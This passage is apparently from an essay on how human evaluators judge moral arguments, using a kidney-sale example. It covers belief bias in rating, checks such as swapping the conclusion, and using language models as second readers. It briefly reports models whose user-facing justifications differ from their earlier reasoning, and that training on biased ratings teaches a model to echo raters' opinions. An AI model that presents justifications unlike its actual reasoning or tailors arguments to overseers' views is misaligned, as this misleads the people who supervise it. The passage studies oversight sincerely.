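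- The state should let adults accept payment for any medical risk that is no greater than the risks it already lets them take for pay. Giving a kidney under good medical care is such a risk. So the state should let adults accept payment for giving a kidney.

The argument is valid. An opponent can deny the first premise, for example because she thinks selling part of one's body differs from doing dangerous work. She can also say that the writer should discuss poverty. But if she writes "the conclusion doesn't follow", she is mistaken, though she may feel just as rigorous as when she caught the invalid step in the argument about Daniel.

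These rejections change which opinions the accepted arguments support. In the filter example, the evaluators accepted 160 of the 200 arguments for believable conclusions and 66 of the 200 for unbelievable ones, so 71 per cent of the accepted arguments supported something they already believed. A company that trained a model on these choices would teach it to argue for the evaluators' opinions, even if the company never asked what those opinions were.

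A strict rule against flawed arguments would make this worse if evaluators applied it mainly to conclusions they disliked. An organisation can reduce the problem by making evaluators justify a rejection as carefully as an acceptance. An evaluator who calls an argument invalid should be able to describe a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. No such situation exists for the argument about medical risk, so that argument is valid.

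### What different checks would catch

Hiding who wrote an argument is easy, and it should help most when evaluators might otherwise think a person wrote it. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, only the human labels made people more lenient towards fallacies. People who saw no label were also slightly less confident about the fallacious comments than about the sound ones (3.82 against 3.93 out of 5), while people who saw a label were about equally confident about both. But hiding who wrote the kidney argument would not reveal any of its five flaws.

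Judging each step separately exposes more flaws. The evaluator lists the premises, says whether each is true, and then says whether each conclusion follows. This should expose "undoubtedly", the generalisation from Daniel and the step to "just". It won't expose the shift in the meaning of "voluntary" unless she also defines the important words, and it won't reveal the missing objection.

People can also examine the right steps and still reason badly. In the second of the 1983 experiments, Evans and colleagues recorded how 48 participants explained or thought through their answers. The six who accepted an invalid argument for a conclusion they doubted had all mentioned both premises.

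A supervisor also can't assume that someone who reasons well once will do so again. In the third experiment, each participant judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 people who accepted one argument, 9 also accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. Even evaluators who have done well before should therefore go through the steps.

Swapping the conclusion uses people's talent for criticising arguments they dislike. A supervisor writes an argument with the same structure for the opposite side:

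- A just transplant system must protect poor people and keep the public's trust. A ban on payment does both. It is therefore just, and the law should keep it.
- Poverty leaves a seller no real alternative, so he acts involuntarily. Taking a kidney from someone involuntarily is assault. So buying a kidney is assault.

Someone who favours payment will quickly object that patients may still die under a ban, and that a seller who signs a consent form has not been assaulted. She then has to ask whether the original argument makes the same mistakes. The second example uses "involuntary" first to mean having no good alternative and then to mean not consenting, so this check can also expose a flaw that the list of steps would miss.

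No experiment has tested this check on moral arguments. Partisans find more flaws in the other side's arguments partly because they are more inclined to reject them, so the swapped version may only make an evaluator more suspicious. To guard against this, she should have to name the faulty step in both versions. The check also takes time, and if the supervisor writes the opposite argument badly, the comparison will prove nothing about the original.

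A language model could act as a second reader, since its judgements should depend little on who supposedly wrote the argument, and it may miss different fallacies than people do. But the models that Nahar and colleagues tested were more confident than people, and most confident about appeals to nature and tradition, the fallacies they treated most leniently. So a supervisor can't rely on the model's uncertainty to decide when to consult a person.

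Rejecting every argument that either a person or a model rejects would discard many good ones. Suppose each accepts 69 per cent of good arguments and 31 per cent of flawed ones, and their mistakes are independent. Only about 10 per cent of the flawed arguments would get past both, but only about 48 per cent of the good ones would. It would be better for the model to point out a step that may be flawed and for the person to decide whether the objection is right. The person may still accept the model's verdict too readily, so she should write down her own first.

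Models may be more useful for finding omissions, because Zhu and Lazar found that they can name most of the considerations philosophers think relevant. Before reading the argument, an evaluator could write her own list of objections to paying kidney donors and ask a model for another. She would then notice that the argument left out poverty. She would still have to decide which omissions matter, because the model's list may be long and no 150-word argument can cover everything on it.

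She can also question the model that wrote the argument. Henselmans and colleagues did this systematically, and most defences failed on whether the model's reasons were enough to support its conclusion, which suggests pressing the model on that point. The weakest defences were about as long as the strongest but contained more words like "might" and "could". Usually the model had narrowed its claim without withdrawing it.

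The argument a reader sees may also be weaker than the one the model started with. Henselmans and colleagues questioned models separately about the reasoning they produced before reaching a verdict and the justification they then gave the user. The models defended the justification slightly less well, though part of this gap may be because they had more text to draw on when defending their earlier reasoning. For at least a fifth of the dilemmas, the justification also relied on a different type of argument from the reasoning. Arguments from consequences were more common in the justifications (16 per cent) than in the earlier reasoning (8 per cent).

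If an evaluator asks the model that wrote the kidney argument who would sell and who would pay, its answer will probably mention poverty and soften "the law should allow it" to "the law could allow it under certain conditions". She should still grade the original argument, because that is the version other readers will see.
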